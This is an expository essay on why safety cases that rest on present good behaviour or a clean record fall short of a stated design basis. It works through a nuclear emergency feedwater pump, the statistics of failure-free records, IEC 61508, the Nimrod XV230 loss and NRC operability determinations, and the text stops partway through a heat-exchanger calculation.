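# Safety cases that show present harmlessness without specifying the threats a system must withstand

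## What is a safety case, and what is a design basis?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers and developers of self-driving cars write safety cases to persuade a regulator, or their own board, to let a system run. A design basis specifies what a piece of equipment must do and the most severe conditions in which it must still do it.

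A safety case can lack a design basis. Suppose a nuclear plant's emergency cooling pump delivers full flow in today's test. The test is good evidence that the pump works today, but much weaker evidence that it would work during an earthquake. A safety case that rested on this test alone would not have to mention earthquakes.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough". In one of the paper's illustrations, a system is too dangerous if its yearly chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence (test results, analyses, expert judgement) supports the arguments. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case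 holds. The burden of proof lies with the author, since readers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. A folder of test reports or a checklist of good practice is not a safety case, because neither contains an argument that the outcome is acceptable.

None of these four parts is a list of things the system must survive. A careful author will include such a list under the objectives or the scope, but a safety case still fits the definition if its scope amounts to "conditions like the ones we tested in".

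In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set out a stricter structure for the argument itself. A claim is a statement that the author wants the reader to accept. Evidence is an observation or document that bears on a claim, and the argument is the chain of steps from the evidence up to the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the higher one must be true as well. If a step is not deductive, the author has to close the gap with a further claim, called a side-claim.

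They also distinguish the "measured claim" from the "useful claim". For the pump, the measured claim is that it delivered full flow at ten o'clock this morning. The useful claim, which no instrument in the plant measures, is that the pump will cool the reactor when the normal water supply fails.

A hazard is a circumstance that arises from a system's job together with its surroundings and could lead to harm. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an aircraft that pitches nose-down without a command from the pilot. For the pump, the hazard is a hot reactor core with too little water to carry the heat away. From here on, "threat" means any accidental or deliberate condition that could make a system cause harm and that the system may be required to withstand. This covers both an earthquake and a saboteur, since either can disable the pump, though many engineers use "threat" only for attackers.

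### Where safety cases came from

Firms in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to assure safety by complying with rules about product design. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push firms to examine the safety of their systems comprehensively. According to Buhl and colleagues, safety cases developed in response to that objection and later spread to defence, aerospace and software. There is limited evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do and they are a recognised best practice in the UK. Critics warn that they can give false assurance, because an adequate safety case is hard to write and review.

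AI researchers, governments and developers took up safety cases in 2024. Buhl and colleagues name Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the developers. That November, Bloomfield and Rushby presented their paper at a Berkeley conference on developers' safety frameworks, held by the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case for a current model uses an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause the harm in question even if it tried. This is the AI version of a bounding argument, which holds that the worst possible outcome is tolerable whatever its cause, so nobody needs to list the causes.

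### Design bases and the pump

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines "design bases" in section 50.2 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In the July 2026 wording, from the government's online edition of the code (eCFR, *§ 50.2 Definitions*), the design bases of a structure, system or component are the specific function it must perform and the values, or ranges of values, that designers chose for its controlling parameters "as reference bounds for design". Those values may come from accepted engineering practice or from an analysis of a postulated accident in which the equipment must perform its function.

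The clearest worked examples are in *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000), published by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade association, and endorsed by the NRC. It covers the auxiliary feedwater system of a pressurised-water reactor, which includes the emergency pump. In this type of reactor, water fed to the steam generators carries heat away from the core. The fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so the water must keep flowing. If the main feedwater supply fails, the auxiliary system must start automatically and take over.

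The values for this function are a minimum flow, a time in seconds within which the flow must arrive, and the highest steam-generator pressure against which the pumps must push it. NEI leaves the numbers blank for each plant to fill in. It also counts the bounding conditions, the worst surroundings in which the equipment must still work, as part of the design basis.

Now put today's test beside these requirements. The operators start one motor-driven pump on an ordinary morning and read the flow meter.

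| Condition | What the plant must be able to show | During today's test |
|---|---|---|
| Main feedwater fails | Enough flow, in time, against the highest pressure | Main feedwater is running |
| All AC power fails | Heat removal for a set number of hours | The grid feeds the motor |
| Earthquake | No loss of the safety function | The ground is still |
| Hot steam from an accident | Safety-grade electrical parts work during and after the worst design-basis accident | The pump room is cool and dry |
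| One component fails | Adequate heat removal by what remains | Everything works |
| Sabotage | Protection against a specified attacker | Nobody attacks |

The requirement in the AC power row applies to the whole system. A motor-driven pump cannot run without electricity, however well it performs today, so NEI's example has two motor-driven pumps and one driven by a steam turbine, in two separate trains. A perfect score for one motor-driven pump does not help the system meet the requirement.

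Some requirements on the pump lie outside the design basis. The auxiliary feedwater piping might fall short of the design pressure in its construction code, but NEI would treat the system as outside its design basis only if the piping could no longer support the heat-removal function. NEI also classifies the provision for running the system periodically as supporting information. These runs check the pump's performance against the design basis.

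Two related terms come from the same rules. The current licensing basis is the full set of requirements and commitments that apply to one plant, including its design basis. Operability is the ability of equipment to perform its specified safety function, and plant staff judge it by their own rules.

### Design-basis events and design basis threats

A design-basis event is a postulated accident or natural event that the system must be shown to withstand. Section 50.2 defines safety-related equipment as what a plant relies on to keep working "during and following design basis events" to shut the reactor down, keep it shut down, preserve the cooling circuit around the core, and limit any release.

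Such an event is defined with a severity. The NRC's definition of a loss-of-coolant accident, as published by CustomsMobile, covers breaks up to a complete break of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling system, with coolant escaping from both broken ends. The NRC also requires important equipment to withstand earthquakes, tornadoes, floods and tsunamis without losing its safety function. The design has to reflect the worst events on record for the site and its surroundings, with a margin for the limits of the record, according to What is Nuclear's *10 CFR 50 App A*.

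Engineers cannot analyse every earthquake or other condition a system might face, because the possibilities are endless. Bloomfield and Rushby write that engineers instead choose justified worst cases that bound the possibilities, such as the largest credible tsunami, and design for those. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that judgements about what is credible are uncertain.

A design basis threat is the counterpart for deliberate attack. It describes the adversaries a plant must defend against "with high assurance", according to the NRC's public explanation, and has been in the agency's rules since 1979. In the June 2026 version, in eCFR's *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials*, the attackers have military training and are willing to kill or be killed. They know enough to find the specific equipment they need to destroy, which could well include a cooling pump. They carry automatic weapons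 and explosives, and may have help from an insider. They may come through one entrance or several at once, and may also use a truck bomb or a boat bomb. The public text is less detailed on other points. Its full entry on computer attack is "A cyber attack", and it does not give the number of attackers.

The rules around both terms are being revised. In June 2026, the NRC proposed changes to its physical security requirements in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), and on July 1 it proposed rewriting core parts of its reactor licensing rules. Its chairman expected the Commission to review a final licensing rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

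NRC engineering inspections in the mid-1980s found that some plant licensees had not adequately maintained their design-basis information. The NRC staff recalled this finding in the draft of *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* and admitted that they had not applied the definition of design bases consistently themselves.

### From the first claim to the second

A current-behaviour check is a test, inspection or record that shows how a system behaves under the conditions present when someone observes it. The difference between such a check and a design basis is easiest to see in symbols. Let *O* be the set of conditions under which someone has observed the system, and *D* the stated set of conditions that it must withstand. Let *H(c)* mean that the system causes unacceptable harm under condition *c*. Then:

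- The current-behaviour claim is: for every *c* in *O*, not *H(c)*.
- The design-basis claim is: for every *c* in *D*, not *H(c)*.

The two have the same form and range over different sets. The first does not entail the second unless the author adds a premise to connect them:

- For every condition *d* in *D* there is a condition *o* in *O* such that, if the system causes no unacceptable harm in *o*, it causes none in *d*.

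With that premise the argument is valid. Each condition in *D* has a partner in *O* where the system caused no unacceptable harm, so the system causes none in the *D* condition either. The premise is a side-claim in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense. An author who goes straight from "the pump passed" to "the pump is safe" has assumed the premise without stating it.

Operators can sometimes support the premise by enlarging *O*. For example, they can disconnect the grid supply and run the pump from the emergency diesel generator, so that loss of grid power becomes a condition they have observed. In other cases, the test is at least as hard as the requirement. A pump that delivers enough water against the highest pressure will normally do so against a lower one. This reasoning applies only to the dimension tested, so a pressure test doesn't show whether the motor would survive hot steam.

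For most accidents neither route is possible, since nobody will break the largest pipe in a working reactor to test the pump. The author then has to calculate from the test condition how the equipment would perform in the accident. In *Operability Determinations* (2019), a manual for its inspectors, the NRC prefers tests in conditions representative of those in which the equipment must work. Where such a test would be unsafe, it says the pass mark should rest on an extrapolation from the test condition to the real one. So a well-chosen pass mark already depends on the design basis. The operators know what "full flow" means this morning because someone has calculated how much water the core would need in an accident.

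The extrapolation can fail in ways that repeating the test would not reveal. The manual describes a loss-of-coolant accident in which the broken pipe whips about and disables a pump meant for that very accident. Even if the pump has passed every test, analysts are not allowed to count on it when they work out how the plant would respond.

A record of no harm is even weaker evidence than a passed test. An auxiliary pump with a seized bearing harms nobody while main feedwater is running, so a plant could run for months with the pump broken and have the same record as a plant with a working one.

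The connecting premise also refers to *D*, so an author who has not stated *D* cannot state the premise or support it. A bounding argument avoids this problem by covering all conditions, but it must then show that no condition could produce an intolerable outcome. It cannot show this for the pump, because a core without cooling is close to the worst possible outcome.

The design-basis claim can be true and the plant can still fail if *D* is the wrong set, for example because the largest earthquake in it is too small. Bloomfield and Rushby think the failures of modern aircraft begin in the same way, with safety requirements that did not deal with all the hazards, often because the hazard analysis was faulty. They know of no accident that happened because engineers failed to verify that a system met its safety requirements, but they are drawing on experience and give no count. Their example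 is the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software could push the nose down on the reading of a single sensor. The designers had not dealt with the likelihood and the hazards of a fault in that sensor.

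## How much does a record without harm prove?

Forty years without an accident is some evidence that a plant is safe. A short calculation shows how much.

### The bound from a clean record

Suppose the chance of a harmful failure is *p* in every year, and that what happens in one year has no effect on the next. The chance of *n* clean years in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high *p* makes a long clean record unlikely, so a long clean record counts against a high *p*. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of *p* that would have given the record less than a 5% chance. The highest value left standing solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so the 95% upper bound is:

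- *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, so for large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*.

After forty years without an accident, an operator can be 95% confident that the yearly chance of one is below about 7%. A plant that averaged one accident every fourteen years would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of a clean forty-year record. To show from the record alone that the yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000, an operator would need about 30,000 years without an accident.

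The bound depends on what the operator counts. The auxiliary feedwater pump is needed only when the main supply fails, so *n* should be the number of times that has happened. If it happened twice in forty years and the pump worked both times, the bound on the pump's chance of failing the next time is 78%. Pooling the records of a hundred plants with forty clean years each gives 4,000 clean years and lowers the bound to about 1 in 1,300 a year, provided that the plants are alike.

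The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. American drivers have roughly one fatality per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, cited by Strigini (2021), calculated that a developer would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its car's fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

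### Splitting the risk by threat

The bound applies to all causes of harm lumped together. To see what it leaves open, split the yearly risk by threat:

- P(harm) = the sum, over all threats, of P(threat) × P(harm given that threat)

(This treats the threats as separate events, with no more than one in a year, which is close enough when they are rare.)

A threat such as a large earthquake might occur at a site once in a thousand years on average, a yearly frequency of 0.001. Under this threat, a weak system fails half the time and a strong one fails 1% of the time. For simplicity, this example assumes that nothing else can harm either system.

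The weak system's yearly chance of harm is 0.001 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000, so its chance of a clean forty-year record is (1 − 0.0005)^40, or 98%. The strong system's yearly chance of harm is 1 in 100,000, and its chance of a clean record is 99.96%. If an operator wanted to show a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, the weak system's risk would be five times the target and the strong system's would be a tenth of it. Yet if an inspector initially thought a plant was equally likely to have either system, forty years without harm should raise the inspector's probability that it has the strong one from 50% to only 50.5%.

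The record is so uninformative because the threat probably never occurred. There is a 96% chance that forty years pass without it, and the two systems behave identically when it is absent. Even a system that fails every time the threat occurs therefore has a 96% chance of a clean record.

Testing a system under the threat itself is far more efficient than observing its ordinary running. If the inspector put the system through five simulated earthquakes of the right size and it survived them all, the result would favour the strong system by about 30 to 1. The plant would have to run for about 7,000 years without harm to give the same odds.

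The record is much better evidence for common threats. If a certain kind of voltage dip hits the plant once a month, it happens 480 times in forty years, and a clean record puts the chance of failure per dip below about 0.6%. An author can therefore rely on the record for frequent threats and find other support for the rest, but this requires a list of the threats and some idea of how often each occurs. Researchers on self-driving cars have begun to track risks this way, and *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a separate failure probability for each kind of situation the car meets.

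How a system handles a threat this rare matters little if the resulting harm would be modest. A delivery robot that bumps into a shelf once in 2,000 years needs no further analysis. For a reactor core, however, a 1 in 2,000 chance of harm each year may be far too high, and the forty-year record cannot rule it out.

### The limits of testing

In aviation, the usual requirement is that a catastrophic failure occur less than once in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, and a modern aircraft has many critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that software met requirements of this kind.

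The best result a tester can get is that a program has run for *t* hours without failing. A tester with no prior opinion about the failure rate should then give it a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of running for another *s* hours without failing. A program that has run without failure for a thousand hours therefore has an even chance of lasting another thousand. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the tester must first watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Likewise, a plant with forty years free of harm and no other evidence of safety has a 95% chance of staying that way for only about two more years.

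Prior knowledge can improve on this, but only if it is very strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the tester wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. The tester essentially has to believe the median is a million hours before the test begins.

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing exposes the common faults early, and the rare ones remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the clean record has to start again after each fix.

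A developer's good track record also adds a little evidence. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its attempts, and the assessor initially knew nothing about it, the expected chance that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, this is about 92%, which leaves a chance of failure of about 8%, far above one in a billion.

Littlewood and Strigini's most relevant point for threats is that "reliability" always means reliability in a particular environment. Testers could not carry a figure from one environment to another, because nobody knew how to measure the stress that an environment puts on software. An engineer can load a bridge beyond anything it will carry and then trust it with less. Software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so there may be no harsher test that covers the milder conditions. An engineer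 can often support the premise that connects observed conditions to required ones when the condition is the pressure on a pump, but that premise is much harder to support for software.

Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and argued that combining separately written versions of a program does not avoid the problem. Suppose two teams write the same program separately, and each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both versions fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours, and neither team has had to test beyond 100,000 hours or so. Butler and Finelli object that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at these levels, because the joint failures that would test the assumption are too rare to observe. Littlewood and Strigini add that some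 inputs are hard for everybody, so a failure in one version makes a failure in the other more likely.

Modest claims are still possible, and Littlewood and Strigini think statistical testing works well for them. They describe two ways regulators had responded to extreme claims. Aviation authorities stopped asking for a number for software errors and asked for good development practice instead. In Britain, draft nuclear guidance from 1991 barred assessors from assuming a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, which pushes designers towards separate back-up systems. The British approach looks sound to me, though perhaps less so to a software vendor, because it limits claims to what the evidence can support.

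### Building confidence from safe operation

Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Strigini later worked on a smaller claim that a clean record can support. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022), they ask how likely a system is to get through a stated period of future operation without a mishap, rather than how low its failure rate is. A regulator deciding whether to license a small fleet for one more year needs only the probability of a mishap in that year.

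Their method starts with a probability *P*, fixed before operation begins, that the system has no fault at all that could cause a mishap. If it has such a fault, it fails with some unknown chance *q* on each demand, for example on each trip. After *T* clean demands, Bayes' theorem gives the chance of *F* more clean ones. For a single value of *q* it is:

- (*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(*T* + *F*)) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*T*)

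Nobody knows *q*, so the method, called conservative Bayesian inference, assumes the value that makes a clean future least likely. The worst fault is neither very common nor very rare, because a common one would have appeared already and a rare one will probably stay hidden throughout the coming period. With *P* at 90% and a future five times as long as the past, the worst fault has about a 69% chance of having stayed hidden so far and an 11% chance of staying hidden through both periods. The chance of a clean future is then still 94%.

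The answer depends only on *P* and on the ratio of future to past use. The values below apply Bishop and colleagues' calculations for 95% confidence to a system that has been in constant use for forty years without causing harm.

| Future period without a mishap | Prior confidence needed that the system has no fault |
|---|---|
| 1.6 years | 7% |
| 8 years | 50% |
| 40 years | 82% |
| 200 years | 92% |
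| 4,000 years | 95% |

The record helps most clearly in the middle of the table, where it raises 82% confidence to 95% for another forty years. In the last row it adds almost nothing, because the assessor must already be 95% sure. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not create evidence from nothing.

This reasoning suits a cautious rollout, in which a developer runs a few cars, gains confidence, and adds more. If the fleet grows at a steady rate, each year includes more driving than the last, so the same confidence covers less calendar time. After one year without harm, a record that would cover five more years for a fleet of constant size covers about a year and a half for a growing one.

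Predicting future safety from a record without harm requires the chance of failure to stay the same, which is certain only if neither the system nor the way people use it changes. The past trips must also come from the same mix of conditions as the future ones, so a developer cannot use a summer's driving to predict a winter's. Bishop and colleagues think these assumptions may well hold for a driverless truck in a mine, but much less often for a consumer car with frequent software updates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later extensions that relax the assumptions a little by letting confidence carry over after a change, if we assume the change was an improvement.

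The method is also limited in what it can do about threats because *P* covers only mishaps that come from the design of the self-driving function. Bishop and colleagues exclude physical breakdowns, fatally reckless driving by others and "acts of God", which account for many of the threats in a nuclear design basis. An author could widen *P* to mean "no fault that would cause harm under any listed threat". But then confidence in *P* has to come from an analysis of those threats, which requires the list. It cannot come from the clean record, because the formula has already counted that record once.

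A clean record can also support a safety analysis that might be wrong. In a worked example by Strigini (2025), engineers have "proved" that the chance of a mishap is 1 in 10 million per mission, and an assessor is 90% sure that the proof is right. If it is wrong, the chance could be 1 in 100. The assessor's overall estimate is therefore about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from doubt about the proof. After 300 safe missions, the estimate calculated from these numbers falls to about 1 in 18,000, because a system with a 1-in-100 chance of failing per mission would probably have failed by then.

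A record of clean missions is good evidence against a mistake that affects ordinary missions. But if the engineers overlooked a condition that occurs once in a million missions and always brings the system down, three hundred clean missions would barely reduce the assessor's doubt about that condition. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders of how badly an assessment made in advance can fail.

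### "Proven in use"

IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems, includes a formal version of the argument from experience. It covers systems such as the controller that shuts down a chemical reactor. A developer who wants to use an existing component in a safety function can claim that it is "proven in use", meaning that operating experience with a specific configuration of the component shows that dangerous design faults are rare enough for that function.

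The amount of failure-free operation a developer needs depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4. For a function that acts only on demand, SIL 1 allows a failure chance of up to 1 in 10 per demand and SIL 4 up to 1 in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer needs about 30 demands without a failure to support the upper limit of SIL 1 and about 30,000 for SIL 4. For a function that works continuously, SIL 4 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, so the developer needs 300 million hours without one. A manufacturer with 10,000 identical units in the field could collect those hours in about three and a half years, but only if users report every dangerous failure.

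A proven-in-use claim holds only for conditions that match the earlier ones closely enough. Where they differ, the developer has to analyse the differences and show that they do not undermine the claim. A valve controller with a flawless history in heated buildings is not proven in use for an offshore platform until the developer has analysed the effects of salt, cold and vibration. This comparison requires a description of both sets of conditions, and the description of the new ones is already part of a design basis.

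The standard also recommends statistical testing of software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it recommends this most strongly at SIL 4, even though it says such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft with a long service history and a safety case. On 2 September 2006, one Nimrod, XV230, was lost on a surveillance mission over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, reports that the crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor eleven minutes after the refuelling. Within a minute, the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew declared an emergency and turned towards Kandahar. They made their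 last radio call five minutes after the first warning, and shortly afterwards a Harrier pilot overhead reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

Fuel had reached a duct in a bay next to the No. 7 fuel tank. The duct carried hot air between engines so that the crew could restart them in flight, and its pipes ran at about 400 degrees. The crew could not get into the bay, which had no fire protection system (Human Factors 101, *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*).

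The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to find out why nobody had dealt with the danger. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) judged that fuel overflowing during the refuelling was the most likely source, with a leaking coupling as a realistic alternative. Much of his report concerned the safety case, which BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team had drawn up with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

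The safety case was meant to find dangers of this kind. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Haddon-Cave (2017) told a nuclear industry audience in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the fatal hazard was among those nobody had properly closed off. The safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression in the bay, where fuel and very hot pipes lay close together. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The project team accepted it as complete during a PowerPoint session.

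Haddon-Cave blamed incompetence and cynicism, but he also found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case therefore became a paperwork exercise.

The 3/*n* rule shows how little evidence supported the assumption. Even if all thirty years had been free of this kind of fire, the 95% upper bound for the fleet would have been close to 10% a year, or one such fire a decade. Counting flights instead of years gives about the same yearly bound, because the bound for each flight is smaller but must be multiplied by the number of flights the fleet makes each year.

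Conditions also changed over those thirty years. The Nimrod entered service in 1969 but gained air-to-air refuelling only in 1982, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers, which studied the case for its own industry. The early flights therefore did not include the operation that probably caused the fire. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* dates the design flaws to 1969, 1979 and 1989, so some of the flying took place before the aircraft had all of them. From the late 1990s the RAF also flew the fleet harder, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, while the aircraft aged and the ministry kept postponing their retirement.

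The Nimrod's record was not clean. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and Haddon-Cave thought that people had come to accept the leaks as normal. In November 2004, while the safety case was still under way, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which he called a missed "wake up call". People who count only disasters will record a flight as safe if fuel leaks but doesn't ignite, although an engineer could see the leak as half of what was needed for the accident.

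The Nimrod safety case listed the fatal hazard but left it unresolved, whereas the pump's safety case never mentions earthquakes. Haddon-Cave believed that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. He recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that their authors would try to manage risks rather than assume safety. He also agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety engineers at the University of York, that a safety case for an old aircraft should begin with its hazards, their causes and the controls on them, and should argue that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe".

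## What does a nuclear operability check establish?

Staff at a nuclear plant regularly find small problems, such as a cracked pipe bracket, a bearing that runs warm, or a certificate missing from a file. The plant then no longer matches its licence exactly, and somebody has to decide whether it can keep running until the problem is fixed. In the US, this decision is called an operability determination.

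The NRC's guidance on these decisions is the 2019 edition of Inspection Manual Chapter 0326, *Operability Determinations*, which the NRC (2026) still listed as current on 28 August 2026.

Under the NRC's definition, a pump is operable if it can perform its specified safety function and if the systems that provide the power, control, cooling water and lubrication it needs for that function can also provide them. This differs from ordinary speech, in which a machine is operable if it runs. An emergency pump can meet the NRC's definition while idle, and running is not enough to meet it.

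The NRC's *Operability Determinations & Functionality Assessments for Conditions Adverse to Quality or Safety* (2015), an earlier edition of the chapter, gives the example of an emergency diesel generator that passes its monthly test, which lasts a few hours. Vibration readings from a bearing could still show that the generator would not last the 30 days an accident might require. The staff should then assess its operability immediately, even though it might pass several more monthly tests. If equipment can no longer perform its function with reasonable reliability, they should call it inoperable even if it would work at that moment.

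### From a cracked bracket to a repair

Suppose a technician finds a crack in a bracket that holds up the auxiliary feedwater piping. Until then, the staff could presume the system was operable because someone had declared it operable, periodic tests had supported that, and nobody had evidence to the contrary.

Under the NRC's guidance, this presumption ends when it becomes apparent that a condition substantively affects the equipment's function, or would do so during an event in which the equipment must work. The crack alone does not end it. A hairline crack in the paint has no such effect, but a crack halfway through the steel might, because the bracket has to hold the pipe during an earthquake. The system is not automatically inoperable once the presumption ends, but the plant must then give a further reason for relying on it.

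The presumption also holds when an inspector has doubts. To challenge the plant's decision, the inspector should bring credible technical evidence that is new or different from what the staff considered. A safety case does almost the reverse, since its author has to persuade a reader who initially assumes that the system is unsafe. The reversal is reasonable if the plant has already met that burden, by showing when it got its licence that the equipment could withstand the listed events.

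The further reason must give "reasonable assurance", which means high confidence but not certainty. It can be based on analysis, a full or partial test, operating experience, engineering judgement or a mixture. For the bracket, engineers would calculate whether the damaged steel could still carry the earthquake load. The NRC lets them use special criteria from the mechanical engineers' code, or a calculation that allows for permanent bending, until the piping meets its normal requirements again.

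Evidence from present behaviour can also help. When another plant reports that a part has failed inside the same model of pump, staff may be unable to see that part in their own pump, but they can look for indirect signs of the failure. Finding none is some evidence that their pump does not have the defect. If the failure would produce no signs, they can compare their pump's running hours and maintenance history with those of similar pumps elsewhere. A clean record is useful here because the staff are checking for a particular defect and know what it would look like.

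A senior reactor operator, a licensed member of the shift crew, decides whether equipment is operable or inoperable, the only two possible answers. Engineers may write the evaluation, but the operator must approve it. The staff must decide without undue delay, and the 2015 edition warned them not to presume that equipment was operable on the grounds that a future analysis might show it.

If the bracket is too weak, the staff can take a compensatory measure, such as fitting a temporary prop. The NRC wants these measures to be simple and to place little burden on the operators. Substituting a person for an automatic system is harder to justify. The staff have to consider how the person would recognise the signal, how long they would take to reach the equipment, and whether heat or radiation would get in the way. A person can never substitute for automatic protection of the reactor's safety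 limits.

Compensatory measures last until the owner resolves the discrepancy for good. As the NRC set out in 2015, the owner can do this by restoring the equipment to its licensed condition, modifying the plant in some other way, or changing the licensing basis to accept the equipment as it is. The last two need a formal review, and some changes need the NRC's approval. The plant can usually keep running during the review if it stays within its licence. The review matters because an owner can, in principle, resolve a mismatch by changing the requirements.

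### Assuming the earthquake

Staff making an operability determination must assume that the design-basis event occurs. For the cracked bracket, they ask whether the piping would hold in the design earthquake, regardless of how likely that earthquake is before the repair.

Equipment is operable if it can perform its safety function, which is needed only when something has gone wrong. The NRC therefore rules out using the probability of an accident or natural event to decide whether equipment is operable. For example, if the design earthquake strikes once in a thousand years on average and repairing damaged piping takes a week, the chance of that earthquake during the repair is about 1 in 52,000. This low probability does not justify calling the piping operable.

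Equipment can have a clean record merely because the threat never occurred. An operability check assumes the threat occurs and assesses only whether the equipment would withstand it, so it is much better evidence than the record, at least for the threats it covers.

Probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often different accident sequences would occur and how they would end, can help the staff decide how urgently to act. Plants also use it to calculate how long they may run with inoperable equipment. The chance of an earthquake can therefore affect the deadline for repairing the bracket, but not whether the piping is operable.

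Staff check operability against the threats in the plant's licensing basis, which includes the design basis. They consider several design-basis events at once only if the licensing basis requires that combination. If the design basis does not include a tsunami, staff can correctly find a pump operable in a room that a tsunami would flood, because the procedure does not require them to consider tsunamis.

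The 2015 edition had a partial remedy. In it, the NRC acknowledged that its requirements could not address every conceivable event and told plants to move to a safe condition if a degraded or nonconforming condition might threaten the public, even if no regulatory document explicitly discussed the danger. The 2019 rewrite omits that instruction. Even when it was in force, the instruction applied only after someone had found something wrong with the equipment, so a sound pump in the path of an unlisted tsunami would not have triggered it.

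The threat can also turn out to be larger than the design basis allows for. In 2011, the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California reported that three nearby faults could produce stronger shaking than the design earthquake, according to the *Differing Professional Opinion* on the case.

### Five descriptions of equipment

The 2015 edition defined several terms for the condition of equipment. The current edition mostly says "condition", but inspectors still use the older terms. The NRC listed an "unanalyzed condition" as a reason to make a determination but didn't define the phrase, and its training material treats it as a separate term. Here it means a plant state outside the bounds assumed in the approved safety analysis. The table's examples are illustrative.

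| Term | Meaning | Example in the auxiliary feedwater system |
|---|---|---|
| Fully qualified | Conforms to the whole current licensing basis | The equipment, calculations and records all match the licence |
| Degraded | Has lost some of its capability or qualification | A worn pump delivers slightly less water than it did when new |
| Nonconforming | Does not meet the licensing basis, or has lost quality through faulty design, construction or testing | The record showing that the motor can survive hot steam is missing |
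| Unanalysed | In a state outside the bounds of the approved analysis | Temporary shielding hangs on a pipe, and no analysis includes its weight |
| Inoperable | Cannot be relied on for its specified safety function | A bearing would fail before the pump had run for as long as an accident requires |

Degraded or nonconforming equipment may still be operable. The motor with the missing record may be in perfect condition, and the worn pump may still deliver more water than the safety analysis requires. If either becomes inoperable, the plant's technical specifications apply. This part of the licence sets the minimum equipment for safe operation, and a plant without that minimum must shut down or take the remedial action the specifications permit (the NRC's *Operability Guidance*).

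Even "fully qualified", the best status on the list, is relative to the licence. A fully qualified pump meets every requirement in the licensing basis but may still be unable to withstand a threat that the basis does not include.

### A wrong number in a cooling calculation

An error on paper shows most clearly how an operability check differs from a check of present behaviour. The following example uses invented numbers. After an accident, a heat exchanger in the emergency cooling system has to pass heat from the reactor's water to river water. The amount it can pass is:

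- *Q* = *U* × *A* × Δ*T*

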